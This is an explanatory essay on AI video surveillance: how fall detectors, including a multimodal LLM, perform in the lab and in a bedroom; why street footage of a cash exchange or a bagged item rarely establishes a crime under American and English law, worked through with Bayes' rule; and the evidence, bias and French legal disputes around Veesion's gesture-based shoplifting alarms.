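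Junca and Junca (2026), in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, tested two conventional fall detectors using a thermal camera, which records heat instead of visible light. They work for Senecta, the company developing the monitor. They built both detectors from staged laboratory falls. The first caught 100% of the laboratory falls by people whose recordings weren't used to build it. The second, which used a simple rule about how far and how fast the top of a warm shape drops, caught 94% on the same basis. Over 76 hours of ordinary life in an occupied bedroom, the first raised false alarms at a rate of 14 a day and the second at 24 a day.

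Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model with no special training on falls, raised no false alarms in those 76 hours. But it caught only 69% of the same laboratory falls and four of the nine falls staged in view of the bedroom camera. The bedroom test covered only one room, and nobody fell there by accident.

### Harmless look-alikes

Lying down to rest is the most obvious look-alike for a fall. Schneider and colleagues labelled "fallen" and "lying" separately because medical professionals told them the difference was essential. Two vision-language models with no training on falls labelled 95% to 97% of the "fallen" clips from UP-Fall as "lying". That is a serious error in a care home, but it is partly understandable. In a staged recording, the person on the floor is a healthy volunteer lying there on purpose, and a clip that starts after the landing may not show whether the person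 fell or lay down.

The wording of a question can also change which events a model reports as falls. Junca and Junca told Gemini that a person going out of view is not a fall. When they deleted that instruction, the model caught all nine visible bedroom falls instead of four, but it also reported a fall both times someone deliberately lay down on the floor.

Models can confuse falls with deliberate movements such as kneeling, which leads to both false alarms and missed falls. One of Ryu and Jung's models gave a person kneeling down on purpose a fall score of 0.64, above its threshold of 0.5. The score dropped to 0.002 after training on other collections. The same model missed a person collapsing gradually from a chair, both before and after that training. Gemini missed 135 of the laboratory falls that Junca and Junca counted, and it described 87 of those as deliberate movements such as crouching,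 kneeling or sitting down. Many of the volunteers got up within seconds, which made their falls look controlled.

Exercise can resemble each part of a fall. Someone doing burpees drops quickly and ends up horizontal, but soon moves again, so a rule that requires stillness after the drop should reject the alert. Someone finishing a yoga session may lie motionless for ten minutes. The slow descent distinguishes this from a fall, but only if the detector captured and stored it.

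Sleeping rough is harder still, because the person may lie on a pavement for hours. A detector that requires a rapid descent should not raise an alert for someone who lay down slowly. One that flags anyone on the ground will raise an alert, and the image may not show whether the person is asleep, drunk or seriously ill. A blanket helps a human reviewer but hides the joints that a pose detector uses.

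### What each error costs

A missed fall can leave an injured person on the floor for hours. *Fall incidents unraveled* lists dehydration, hypothermia, pressure ulcers, pneumonia and death among the risks. Junca and Junca cite a study of people over 90 in which about 80% of those who fell couldn't get up by themselves after at least one fall. Three in ten of that group lay on the floor for an hour or more. Most had a call alarm available but didn't use it, which is the best argument for a detector that needs no action from the person.

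The consequences of a false alert depend mainly on the response. Several systems first ask whether the person is all right. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes an emergency system on a four-legged robot that can start a 60-second check when someone lies on a sofa or dozes in a chair. The user ends the check by saying "okay" or pressing a button. Someone fast asleep may do neither, and the system then treats the nap as an emergency.

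A simple calculation shows how many false alerts are worth accepting. Let *b* be the benefit of reaching an injured person and *c* the cost of disturbing someone for nothing. Responding does more good than harm on average when the precision *p* satisfies:

$$p > \frac{c}{b + c}$$

If reaching an injured person matters 100 times as much as avoiding a disturbance, a precision of about 1% is enough. Debard and colleagues' detector had a precision of 0.35% on real footage, below even this lenient threshold. The calculation also ignores the way annoyance builds up over repeated disturbances. Junca and Junca expect a household to switch off a system that interrupts it twice a day, after which the system detects no falls.

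If the system mistakes someone sleeping rough for a person who has fallen, police officers may wake them, ask for identification or tell them to move on, which is far more harmful than a spoken question at home. If a correct alert does only ten times as much good as a false one does harm, at least about 9% of alerts must be correct for the good to outweigh the harm. This matters for public systems such as the French one, which looked for people on the ground in Paris and Cannes during the Olympic trial. Sending an outreach worker or a medic instead would make false alerts less harmful without changing the software, and would probably help more if the person were ill.

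## Theft, vandalism and drug sales: what the law asks and the camera cannot see

On 4 May 2001, two plainclothes police officers were watching a street corner in North Philadelphia. Nathan Dunlap walked up to a man standing there, spoke to him briefly, gave him money and received small objects. Officer Devlin saw the exchange and radioed a description. A colleague stopped Dunlap nearby and found three packets of crack cocaine.

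Devlin had guessed correctly, but American courts judge an arrest by what the police knew before they made it. The police need probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonably cautious person to believe the suspect has committed or is committing a crime. A video system is in much the same position as Devlin, since it has to raise an alert before anyone searches a pocket.

### One exchange, several courts

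Devlin had been a police officer for almost five years and had spent nine months in a drug unit. He testified that he had taken part in 15 or 20 drug arrests in the area, which he described as residential and high in drug crime. The trial court accepted that he had probable cause, and an appeal court agreed, five to four. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Commonwealth v. Dunlap* in December 2007.

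The court held that an officer's training and experience are a "lens" through which judges view what the officer saw, not separate evidence of probable cause. The officer must explain how that experience bears on the facts of the case. Even with Devlin's experience taken into account, one exchange of cash for unidentified objects in a high-crime area did not amount to probable cause. Devlin had seen no drugs or drug packaging and had received no tip, and Dunlap hadn't run away.

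The justices contrasted this with a 1973 case, *Lawson*, in which officers with binoculars watched a couple make three sales. Each time, the husband took the money and the wife took a small item from a sack hidden in her clothes. The 1973 court listed relevant factors, including the time, the place, the number of transactions, where the seller keeps the items, and the participants' "movements and manners". Justice Saylor, who agreed with the result in Dunlap's case, pointed out that nothing in Devlin's testimony distinguished the exchange from a lawful one, such as making change for a dollar.

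Two justices dissented. Eakin (2007) argued that a drug sale is often, if not always, the most plausible explanation for a furtive exchange on a street corner. Eakin had never come across an even arguably likely innocent explanation in similar cases. Justice Castille compared a police officer to a doctor testifying as an expert, whose knowledge is itself evidence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and Chief Justice Roberts (2008) objected in *Pennsylvania v. Dunlap*. Roberts noted that the exchange took place far from any legitimate business and that police don't have to rule out every innocent explanation.

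Eakin's observation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because judges mostly hear about these exchanges when a search has turned up drugs. If the police search someone and find only loose change, that person has no conviction to appeal, so judges never hear the innocent explanation.

The New Jersey Supreme Court had already reached the opposite conclusion in *State v. Moore* (2004). Through binoculars, a detective with 12 years' service had watched two men walk to the back of a vacant lot in Atlantic City with a third man and each give the third man money for a small object. The court found probable cause in the detective's experience, the area's reputation for drug dealing and what he had seen. A dissenting justice called it a close case and thought the police might have had grounds to stop and question the men, but not to arrest them. New Jersey courts were still applying the decision to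 such exchanges in 2018.

Pennsylvania moved closer to that position in 2009, when its Supreme Court decided *Commonwealth v. Thompson*. The officer had seen several hundred exchanges of the same kind and made several hundred arrests for them. This time the court accepted experience as a relevant factor, provided that the officer explains how it connects to the facts. The court also relied on the late hour and the neighbourhood. In dissent, Justice Todd thought the majority had effectively overruled the 2007 decision while claiming to clarify it.

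A fixed camera may show even less than Devlin saw. In a 2017 New Jersey court case, a police officer described street-camera footage of a suspected drug sale. A truck stopped, a man went to its window, ran off and came back with something, and the truck left. Then the same thing happened with a red car. But the officer couldn't make out faces and never saw money change hands, because a tree was in the way.

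### What each offence requires

The statutes of England and Wales are convenient here because they set out each offence in a sentence or two. Under the *Theft Act 1968*, theft has five elements:

- The person appropriates something, which means assuming an owner's rights over it, usually by taking it.
- It is property, which covers money and almost any object but only rarely land.
- It belongs to someone else, who may own it or merely possess or control it.
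- The person acts dishonestly.
- The person intends to deprive the other permanently.

Video usually shows that a person took property, but theft also depends on who owns it and on the person's state of mind. Taking property is not dishonest if the person believes they have a legal right to it or that the owner would agree. A traveller who picks up someone else's black suitcase at an airport, thinking it is their own, therefore commits no theft, although the footage looks the same as footage of a theft.

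Sometimes there is no suspicious act to film. Someone who borrows a drill honestly and later decides to keep it appropriates it when they make that decision, even if the drill is sitting in a cupboard at the time. Under the Act, picking wild mushrooms on another person's land isn't theft unless the picker does it for sale or another commercial purpose, so even a perfect recording of someone filling a basket would not establish whether it was theft.

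Robbery is theft plus force, or the threat of immediate force, used in order to steal. Because robbery requires theft, a woman who wrestles her own phone back from a pickpocket does not commit it. Even when nobody disputes what happened, it can be unclear whether an act is robbery. In *RP & Ors v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2012), the court had to decide whether snatching a cigarette from someone's hand counted as "force", a question that better footage would not have answered.

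The *Criminal Damage Act 1971* makes it an offence to intentionally or recklessly destroy or damage another person's property without lawful excuse. A person has a lawful excuse if they honestly believed that whoever was entitled to consent to the damage had consented or would have, even if that belief was unreasonable. A builder who misreads an address and knocks down the wrong garden wall therefore has an excuse.

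The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 makes it unlawful to supply a controlled drug to another person, or to offer to do so, unless regulations allow it. The relevant section doesn't mention payment, so the cash that caught Devlin's attention does not determine whether a supply was unlawful. An offer is enough even if nothing changes hands, and a camera without audio would miss it.

| Offence | Visible pattern | Deciding fact outside the picture | Lawful look-alike |
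|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Someone picks up an object and leaves with it | Ownership, consent, payment, or the intention to keep it | Collecting one's own parcel, or borrowing a neighbour's ladder |
| Robbery | Someone pulls an object away from another person | Whose it is, and whether the force was used to steal it | Taking back one's own phone, or friends fooling around |
| Criminal damage | Someone smashes a window or paints a wall | Ownership, or belief in the owner's consent | A locked-out householder, or an artist with a commission |
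| Drug supply | A small object changes hands, perhaps for cash | The substance, and any authority to supply it | Selling a cigarette, or making change |

Shops add another look-alike, because customers also put goods into their own bags before paying.

### Why the footage leaves the odds unchanged

Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence on a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, where a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it:

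$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{footage} \mid \text{offence})}{P(\text{footage} \mid \text{lawful act})}$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often an offence would produce this footage with how often a lawful act would. If both would produce it equally often, the ratio is 1 and the footage does not change the odds.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 cash exchanges on a certain corner are drug sales, and that the other 80 involve cigarettes, small debts or change. If the exchanges all look the same, the odds that any one of them is a drug sale are 1/4 before anyone watches the footage and 1/4 × 1 = 1/4 afterwards, so the chance stays at 20%.

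The prior in this calculation is the share of *exchanges* that are drug sales, not the share of all footage that shows them. A detector is useful for finding exchanges among thousands of people walking past, but it can't distinguish lawful exchanges from unlawful ones.

A detector could fail in this way and still score almost perfectly on a standard benchmark. Suppose a million clips contain 100 exchanges, 20 of which are drug sales. A perfect exchange detector gives every exchange a score of 1 and every other clip a 0. Its AUC for drug sales is 99.996%, because nearly all the clips without a drug sale show no exchange at all. Yet only 20% of its alerts are drug sales, and its AUC among the exchanges alone is 50%, the same as guessing. Moving the threshold can't separate the drug sales from the other exchanges, since they all have the same score.

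More training examples of the same view don't help either. Suppose researchers collect 10,000 exchanges from that corner and use laboratory tests to label each one correctly. If the pictures are identical and 20% of the exchanges were drug sales, a model can do no better than give every exchange a score of 0.2. If the clips came from police evidence files instead, where perhaps nine in ten exchanges were drug sales, the same pictures would get a score of 0.9, because the score depends on how the clips were collected.

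A different kind of evidence can change the odds of theft. In one UCF-Crime video that new annotators could not classify, a man carries a box away from a doorway. The table below uses invented figures for a case like this, and each row starts from a 10% chance of theft, or odds of 1 to 9.

| Evidence | How often, if theft | How often, if lawful | Likelihood ratio | Chance of theft afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
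| Footage of the man lifting the box | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |
| A second camera showing the same movement | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |
| Earlier footage of him unlocking the door with a key | 2% | 60% | 1/30 | 0.4% |
| A resident's report of a missing parcel that day | 60% | 3% | 20 | 69% |

The earlier footage comes from the same camera as the first row, so the system could already have it if it keeps recordings and can connect the two moments. Till records can show whether a bag of shopping was paid for, and a building permit can show whether a man breaking up a wall is authorized to do so. A carry permit may similarly show whether someone with a gun is allowed to carry it.

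A sharper camera helps only if it shows a difference between the two acts. In an earlier Pennsylvania case, an officer noticed an object under a car seat and recognised the wrapping, having seen about fifty similar drug packages. The wrapping was a much better reason for suspicion than 13 years of service, because few lawful objects are wrapped that way.

### Small differences in manner

In practice, however, criminal and innocent acts rarely look identical. A drug seller may look around before reaching into a pocket, and a thief may walk faster than an owner. The 1973 list of factors included people's manner, and a model that compares thousands of clips might detect differences too slight for a person to notice. The ratio would then be above 1, and the footage would be evidence.

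Suppose people look around nervously in 60% of drug sales and 20% of lawful exchanges. The likelihood ratio is 3, so seeing this behavior raises a 20% prior probability of a drug sale to 43%. Several such signs could raise it further, but their ratios can be multiplied together only if the signs are independent. Looking around, hurrying away and keeping hands in pockets may all come from the same nervousness, so they shouldn't count as three separate pieces of evidence.

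Nervousness also has lawful causes. In *State v. Pineiro*, another decision of New Jersey's highest court (Wallace, 2004), one man had just handed another a cigarette packet when they noticed a police officer, looked shocked and turned to leave. The officer had cleared one of them off street corners in the area before, and Wallace noted that they may have left because they expected him to do it again. If heavy policing makes people look around in 50% of lawful exchanges, the likelihood ratio drops from 3 to 1.2, which raises the 20% prior to only 23%.

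Repeated exchanges are a better clue. In the 2009 case, Castille asked how several exchanges could justify an arrest if each one was innocent enough to justify nothing. The number of exchanges is separate evidence, even if each exchange has a likelihood ratio of 1 and multiplying those ratios still gives 1. Suppose half of all drug sellers make at least three exchanges an hour, while only 2% of other people who take cash for something small on the street do so. Seeing three in an hour gives a likelihood ratio of 25 and raises a 20% chance of dealing to 86%. The 2% would mostly be people selling other things, such as loose cigarettes or phone chargers, and they would attract nearly all the false alerts.

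Suspicion also requires less than proof. Even an arrest doesn't require guilt to be more likely than innocence, though American courts refuse to put a percentage on probable cause. A brief stop requires even less. In the cigarette-packet case, the officer knew that one man had a history of drug use and that intelligence reports named the other as a suspected dealer. Wallace held that this knowledge, together with the handover and the men's reaction, justified stopping them but not searching them without a warrant. The packet turned out to contain suspected heroin.

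This reply is correct but incomplete. A report of "cash exchanged for a small object" may be accurate, and a 20% or 43% chance of a drug sale could be a good reason for an operator to keep watching, but it would be a poor reason to send officers to make an arrest. If the software labels the exchange "drug sale", it adds a claim about the substance that nobody has checked, and the person who receives the alert may take it as established.

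A detector can rely on small differences in manner between offenders and other people only if researchers show that those differences appear in footage from ordinary cameras and persist in a new place. Staged examples are particularly risky because a volunteer pretending to steal may act furtively, as people imagine thieves do.

### When the neighbourhood sets the prior

If the footage adds little, the result depends mostly on the prior, and the easiest prior to obtain is the local crime rate. For example, two streets might each have 1,000 cash exchanges, of which 300 are drug sales on the first street and 20 on the second. The exchanges look the same on both streets, and the system raises an alert when the chance of a drug sale is above 25%.

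On the first street it flags everyone, including 700 people who have done nothing wrong. On the second it flags nobody and misses all 20 sales. A lawful exchange therefore always triggers an alert on the first street and never on the second, although the people behaved identically. Both priors are correct in this example, so the difference doesn't come from an error in the statistics.

Real priors are often less accurate, and the system's own records can make them worse. If police check every alert in the example, they record 300 drug sales on the first street and none on the second. Updating the priors from those records would lower the second street's to zero. But the records would be the same if the second street had 300 drug sales too, because nobody checked there. Occasionally checking exchanges that raised no alert would expose the mistake, but police would have to stop people without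 grounds for suspicion.

The Pennsylvania judges debated the same problem without using numbers. In the 2009 case, one justice agreed that experience counts but objected that the location had become the deciding factor. If location decides, friends who shake hands in a high-crime area could be searched, while friends who do the same elsewhere would not be. In 2007, Saylor had proposed a narrower use of location, quoting a legal scholar who would consider an area's crime problem only when interpreting facts that are already highly suspicious. In terms of Bayes' rule, the footage would need a likelihood ratio well above 1 before the neighbourhood could change the decision.

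Castille's answer was that the US Supreme Court treats local crime problems as relevant, and that ignoring them leaves law-abiding residents of these neighbourhoods without protection. It is a fair point about probability, since 30% and 2% really are different. But those same residents also receive the false alerts. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an exchange is a drug sale, and someone still has to decide how many innocent people it is acceptable to stop. Courts at least hear that argument in public, whereas a neighbourhood prior inside a model may be invisible to the operator. (Researchers have looked for neighbourhood effects in models that judge doorbell videos.)

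### Normal in one place, abnormal in another

Location is more straightforward to use when the rule itself depends on it. For example, cycling is normal on a road but may be forbidden in a pedestrian square. Unlike ownership, location is easy to supply to the system, because the operator knows where each camera is. Yet *Advancing Video Anomaly Detection* (2024) reports that older research datasets generally neglected events that are normal in one scene and abnormal in another.

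NWPU Campus, which researchers at Northwestern Polytechnical University in China published in 2023, was the first collection to include such events deliberately. *Video Anomaly Detection in 10 Years* (2024) reports that the footage came from cameras at 43 places on a campus and that more than 30 volunteers performed normal and abnormal activities. The collection has 305 training videos and 242 test videos, about 16 hours in all. *Unveiling Context-Related Anomalies* (2024) notes that the training videos show only normal behaviour.

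A detector trained on all 43 places together may wrongly treat cycling as normal everywhere if its training videos show plenty of cycling on roads. To help prevent this, *A Unified Score Matching Paradigm for Video Anomaly Detection and Anticipation* (2026) gives its model a code of 768 numbers for the scene category alongside the pictures, so that the same movement can receive different scores in different scenes.

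This works for differences between scenes, but rules can also change within one camera's view. Mumcu and colleagues give the example of a place where people often walk on the grass in one area and never in another. A single code for the whole scene doesn't distinguish the two areas, so the model also needs to learn what is normal at each position in the picture. This is feasible for a fixed camera with enough footage.

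NWPU Campus is still in use, but place-dependent events are a small part of it. Its successor's creators list four kinds of them, against 28 other kinds of anomaly. *Beyond Isolated Entities* (2026) avoids them by testing on a hand-picked subset of events considered abnormal in any scene, including climbing, fighting and stealing. Stealing may not depend on the scene, but it depends on ownership. When volunteers perform the events, the researchers presumably know which ones are thefts because they arranged them. A detector on a real campus has no such information when a student picks up a rucksack.

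*CueBench* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the successor from the same university, collects 2,950 YouTube videos totalling 54.5 hours and describes what happens in them by event, scene and attribute. For example, crossing a road is normal at a zebra crossing on a green light but not when jaywalking, and climbing a cliff is abnormal only without safety gear. Of the 32 kinds of event, 14 depend on context in this way and 18 always count as abnormal. Only 440 of the 1,443 combinations in the test videos also appear in the training videos, so a model can't succeed by memorising the combinations it was trained on.

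Models were better at naming events than at identifying anomalies together with their context. Yu and colleagues use a score that gives partial credit when an answer is close to the right one in a tree of categories. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 24% on naming events but only about 3% on identifying anomalies with their context. A small model that Yu and colleagues trained for the task scored 49% on naming and between 8% and 14% on anomalies with context.

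These figures are not error rates, because the published formula divides the credit by the product of the number of answers and the number of correct items. A perfect answer to a video with two items therefore scores only 50%. Gemini 1.5 Flash dates from 2024, so its result is a poor guide to current models. The gain from training is more informative, because the trained model started as an ordinary open model that scored about 2% on the same anomaly task.

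Most of the context in these examples is visible, such as a traffic light or a climbing rope. Yu and colleagues list vandalism among the 18 events that are abnormal everywhere. That is true almost by definition, since people only call damage vandalism if they have judged it to be wrong. A video model has to start with something more basic, such as a man hitting a fence with a hammer. Under the *Criminal Damage Act 1971*, he commits no offence if the fence is his own or if he honestly believes that its owner agreed.

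## Shoplifting alarms based on gestures

Veesion, a French company founded in 2018, sells shops software designed to detect theft from customers' hand movements. A camera can record a hand going into a bag, but not whether the customer means to pay. By May 2025, more than 6,000 shops in 25 countries were using the software, according to The Next Web's *US shoplifting ‘epidemic’ sparks demand for French AI cameras* (2025). France's data-protection regulator says that shops there may not use such software until parliament passes a law allowing it.

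### From a hand movement to a clip

Veesion's *In-store cameras* (2023) describes a program that runs on the shop's existing video recorder. It detects people, locates the parts of their bodies, and recognises objects that could hold hidden goods, such as trolleys, rucksacks, shopping bags and handbags. It uses this information to estimate how likely a movement is to be part of an attempted theft. If the likelihood is high, the program sends a video alert to the person in charge of security, who can step in on the shop floor or wait at the checkout. Veesion calls such a result an "anomaly", but the software looks for particular gestures, so it is closer to an event detector than to a model trained only on ordinary footage.

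The description mentions bags and body parts but not the goods. A program that mainly tracks a hand moving towards a pocket would have trouble telling a chocolate bar from a phone. Nicolas Freby, who manages a Carrefour supermarket in Bordeaux that adopted the software early, told Badets (2024), in *Dans ce supermarché, l’IA détecte les vols à l’étalage*, that at first the software sent an alert whenever a shopper pocketed a phone. He said it had worked very well since then.

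The Bordeaux shop has about 30 cameras. When one of them picks up a suspicious gesture, the manager and the security guard each get a ten-second clip on their phones. Badets watched one in which a woman slipped a cheese into her coat. The software also looks for people taking products out of their packaging or grabbing several items in quick succession.

Some thefts involve no unusual gesture. One man printed €3 barcodes at home and stuck them on €30 bottles of wine, which he then paid for at the till. He did this 11 times. Freby noticed only because the stock records showed too few expensive bottles and too many cheap ones.

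### An item goes into a bag

Putting something into a personal bag is the simplest of these gestures, and it has many innocent explanations. The guard in Bordeaux therefore waits to see whether the customer takes the item out at the till. This rule is sensible, but it clears fewer people than it seems to.

| What the customer did | What happens at the till | What would clear the customer |
|---|---|---|
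| Used a reusable bag instead of a basket | The goods come out and the customer pays | The payment |
| Put an item in the bag, then returned it to a shelf | Nothing comes out | Footage of the return |
| Put away a phone | Nothing comes out | A clip sharp enough to show the phone |
| Put away medicine brought from home | Nothing comes out | A pharmacy label or an earlier receipt |
| Put milk under a pushchair and forgot it | The milk leaves the shop unpaid | Probably only the customer's own explanation |

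Checking whether customers pay at the till clears only the one with the reusable bag. The people with the phone and the medicine have nothing to pay for, so they walk past the till as a thief would. If the guard has mistaken the phone for merchandise, seeing its owner walk past will seem to confirm a theft. A ten-second clip also ends too early to show a customer changing their mind and putting the item back three aisles later.

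Suppose a shop gets 28 alerts in a day, of which 8 are thefts. Of the other 20, 12 are for the customer's own belongings, 6 for goods the customer later pays for, and 2 for goods the customer puts back on a shelf. Precision, the share of alerts that are thefts, is 8 out of 28, or 29%. If a guard waits at the till to see who pays, the guard can rule out the 6 alerts for paid goods, which raises precision to 36%. If the guard also studies the clips and recognises 10 of the 12 personal belongings, precision rises to 67%. Most of the improvement in this example comes from identifying the object, which depends on a good picture and a careful guard.

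Badets's article includes a mother who "forgets" a pack of milk in a pushchair among its examples of what the software catches. This case is different because the shop really does lose the milk. The word "forgets" may be ironic, but a parent who truly forgot was not dishonest, and theft in English law requires dishonesty. A guard who asks about the milk before accusing the parent avoids assuming dishonesty and gives the parent a chance to pay.

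### Before the till and after it

Badets explains that in France a theft is complete only once the customer passes the till, not when they put an article in a bag. An alert from the aisle therefore usually reports something that is not yet an offence and may never become one. In England and Wales, a theft can be complete as soon as a shopper dishonestly hides goods in the aisle, intending to keep them, but that intention is much easier to prove after the shopper has passed a till without paying.

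Some American states give more weight to the act of hiding goods. Virginia's shoplifting statute treats wilful concealment of goods inside the shop as prima facie evidence of intent to defraud, which establishes the intent unless other evidence contradicts it. Pennsylvania has a similar presumption about people who intentionally conceal goods they have not bought. North Carolina goes further and makes it an offence in itself to wilfully conceal unpaid goods, without authority, while still in the shop.

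The same clip can therefore have much greater legal weight in Virginia than in Bordeaux. A prosecutor in these states still has to show that the goods belonged to the shop and that the customer hid them on purpose. Groceries visible in an open reusable bag are hardly concealed, and a presumption about merchandise doesn't apply to a customer's own phone.

### Claimed savings and missing counts

Shopkeepers who use the software say it pays for itself. Freby pays €250 a month and recovers about €800 worth of goods, mostly by making people pay for what they hid. *French supermarkets are turning to AI to catch shoplifters* (Farrant, 2026) reports figures from two others. Arul Judson, who runs a supermarket, lost nearly €60,000 in the first year without the software and says losses have since fallen by about half. Latifa Gharbi, a pharmacist in Paris, pays €200 a month and estimates that she saves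 €4,000 a year. If that estimate doesn't already subtract the subscription, her net gain is €1,600 a year.

Veesion told Badets that its software multiplies the number of detected thefts by 3.5. In *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles*, Midy (2026), the member of parliament who wants to legalise such systems, says they reduce theft by 20% to 50%. Midy also says that theft can cost a shop up to 4% of its turnover, while the average profit margin is 2%. By those figures, halving the worst losses could nearly double a shop's profit, which helps explain why owners already use these systems before they are legal.

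These are claims by people who sell, use or promote the software, and none comes with a comparison group. A shop's losses can also fall because it hires a guard, moves the spirits behind the counter or one persistent thief stops coming. Freby says the most damaging thieves are regulars who take €10 or €30 worth of goods on every visit, so catching two or three of them could change a shop's figures a lot.

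The value of the claimed 3.5-fold increase also depends on how many thefts a shop caught before. A shop that used to catch 2 of 20 thefts a month would now catch 7 and still miss 13. The figure also doesn't include false alerts. A shop could detect 3.5 times as many thefts while wrongly suspecting ten times as many customers, and its accounts would show the recovered goods but not the false alerts.

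No independent measurement of Veesion's recall or precision appears to be public. The nearest evidence comes from academic work on similar detectors, which has few real thefts to test on. *Exploring Pose-Based Anomaly Detection for Retail Security* (2025) introduced PoseLift, a set of real shoplifting incidents reduced to stick figures, with 43 thefts in its test set. *From Offline to Periodic Adaptation for Pose-Based Shoplifting Detection* added a larger collection, RetailS, with nearly 20 million frames of normal shopping for training. For testing, it has only 53 real thefts, supplemented by 898 staged ones.

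The 53 real thefts take up 1,933 frames, an average of about 36 each. At 25 frames a second, that leaves roughly a second and a half to catch the gesture. The test set has only 2,432 normal frames, so 44% of it shows shoplifting. Precision measured on it would be far higher than in a real shop, where shoplifting is much rarer.

It isn't always clear whether software is detecting the thefts. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) describes "smart" cameras in some French retail chains that were supposed to alert guards automatically, but workers on the outskirts of Antananarivo, Madagascar, were watching for the thefts. A shop manager who checked the accuracy of those alerts would have been measuring how well the workers spotted theft.

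More often, such workers prepare the training data. For *The problem with annotation*, Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli (2023) interviewed 26 data workers and eight employees of French start-ups. One of their two cases was an algorithm for detecting shoplifters. They conclude that this kind of AI moves work abroad instead of automating it away. Separately, a journalist reporting for the Pulitzer Center's *Workplace Surveillance* (2025) met people in Madagascar who had worked on Veesion's software. If annotators decide which movements count as suspicious, their judgement becomes part of the detector, even when nobody watches the live footage.

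### Whether gestures are neutral

Veesion's strongest argument for its approach is that analysing gestures avoids discrimination by physical appearance, including skin colour. In *Response to Public consultation n°10/2024 about Guidelines 1/2024* (2024), a submission to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, the company says that human guards often go by facial features, while its software relies on "neutral gestures" and therefore poses no risk of such discrimination. *Shopformer* (2025), an academic paper on detecting shoplifting from body posture, makes the milder claim that working from stick figures "reduces bias".

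One example in Badets's article is a grandfather with a camembert in his coat. A guard who follows young men around the shop will miss him, but software that reacts to the hand movement may catch him. Leaving faces out of the analysis also removes one direct source of discrimination.

Some customers make lawful gestures that look like shoplifting far more often than others, because people's gestures depend on their bodies and on what they have to carry. A wheelchair user who can't push a trolley may put goods on their lap or in a bag hanging from the chair. Someone with poor eyesight may hold a packet close to their face and chest to read it. A person with a tremor may touch an item several times before getting hold of it, and one with diabetes may reach into a bag for glucose tablets in an aisle.

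Clothing causes a similar problem. Veesion told The Next Web that its system registers movements, not clothes, but slipping an object into clothing is one of the gestures it looks for. A long coat or loose robe can hide the hands and make it hard to see where an object went. Parents and other carers also have more to put away. They hand a child a toy and take it back, rummage in a changing bag, and use the basket under the pushchair because both hands are busy. If most of these carers are women, a gesture detector could wrongly flag women more often than men, even if it has no information about sex.

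Badets reports that an early investor, a security specialist from Bordeaux, helped Veesion decide which gestures to look for. Such expertise is useful, but it is based on the thieves whom guards have noticed. If guards have watched some groups more closely than others, the list of gestures may best fit the habits of the groups they watched most.

A person then reviews the clip, which shows the customer's face, age and clothes. Suppose the software wrongly flags 100 customers from each of two groups, and the guard approaches 10 from one group and 30 from the other. The second group then faces three times as many false accusations, even though the software flagged both equally. The company describes this review as a safeguard, and it does catch mistakes, but it also brings back the human judgement that gesture scoring was supposed to remove.

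Critics have not measured the problem either. Jean-François Coulomme, a left-wing member of parliament, told Midy's committee that video analysis targets the same people everywhere: the poorest, ethnic minorities and the homeless. He cited no figures from shops. To settle the question, researchers would have to record false alerts and approaches by staff for different groups of customers. Software that stores nothing about race or disability can't supply those figures, so they would have to label a sample of the clips by hand.

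### A right to object that nobody can use

The legal dispute in France is mainly about the right to object. Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, an organisation can process personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest", but the people concerned can object. The French regulator, the CNIL, concluded in 2022 that this right can't work for theft alarms, since a thief could opt out. Only a law can set the right aside, so in the CNIL's view shops need one before they use the software. Nacera Bekhat, a senior CNIL official, confirmed that position in an interview with Baqué (2025), *Nacera Bekhat, CNIL*, and added that the law would need strong safeguards.

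In its response to the CNIL's consultation, Veesion (2022) said that an objection was technically easy to honour. A customer could scan a QR code to switch off the camera anonymously, or press a button at the entrance. The company also pointed out that an organisation can refuse an objection if it has compelling reasons, which may include protecting property.

These two answers are hard to reconcile. If one customer's QR code switches off a camera, the camera also stops detecting theft by everyone else in the aisle. But if the shop refuses every objection because it needs to prevent theft, pressing the button at the entrance has no effect.

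By 2024 Veesion was arguing more directly that no special law is necessary. *Response to Public consultation n°10/2024 about Guidelines 1/2024* lists the three conditions for relying on legitimate interest: the interest must be legitimate, the processing must be necessary for it, and the effect on people's rights must not be disproportionate. Veesion says it meets all three and that the CNIL has invented a fourth. It adds that the CNIL has no evidence that thieves would opt out, since many don't plan their thefts and few would want to draw attention to themselves.

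That last point is fair about impulsive thieves, but not about the regulars who take something at every visit, because they would quickly learn to press the button. Midy, who wants to make the software legal, told the committee that a right to object would not be very workable, which is close to what the CNIL had said.

The submission is weaker on privacy. It says there is no risk that the system will let anyone identify a person. Even if the software does not measure faces, it sends staff a video of a customer who is still in the shop so that they can find that customer. *In-store cameras* says guards can show the recording to the suspect as evidence. A shopkeeper who knows the regulars will often recognise the person too.

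The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, issued an interim order in a case about Veesion on 21 June 2024 (no. 495153). The Pulitzer Center's account and *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), by the campaign group La Quadrature du Net, both say that the court deemed the product illegal. An interim order is a provisional decision on an urgent application, so it carries less authority than a full judgment. The order is still a bad sign for Veesion, which had hoped to show that existing law was enough.

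A ruling in January 2026 reached a similar conclusion. The Conseil d'État's *Nice* announcement explains that the city of Nice could not run algorithms on cameras at school entrances, because France's internal security code allows the cameras but not systematic automatic analysis of their images. The case concerned public streets, but the same code covers cameras in shops open to the public, so the reasoning may well extend to them.

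Midy's bill, no. 1142, would settle the matter by authorising the software in shops and shopping centres. The original text created a permanent permission. On 28 January 2026 the National Assembly's law committee rewrote it as a trial lasting until the end of 2031, with these main conditions:

- The software may only look for theft, in real time, from a list of events that the government sets by decree.
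- It may not use biometric data or connect to other databases, and no decision about a person may rest on an alert alone.
- The prefect, the state's local representative, must authorise each use, for up to five years.
- The shop must tell customers before they enter and keep a register of alerts.
- Nobody may use the footage to train the software.

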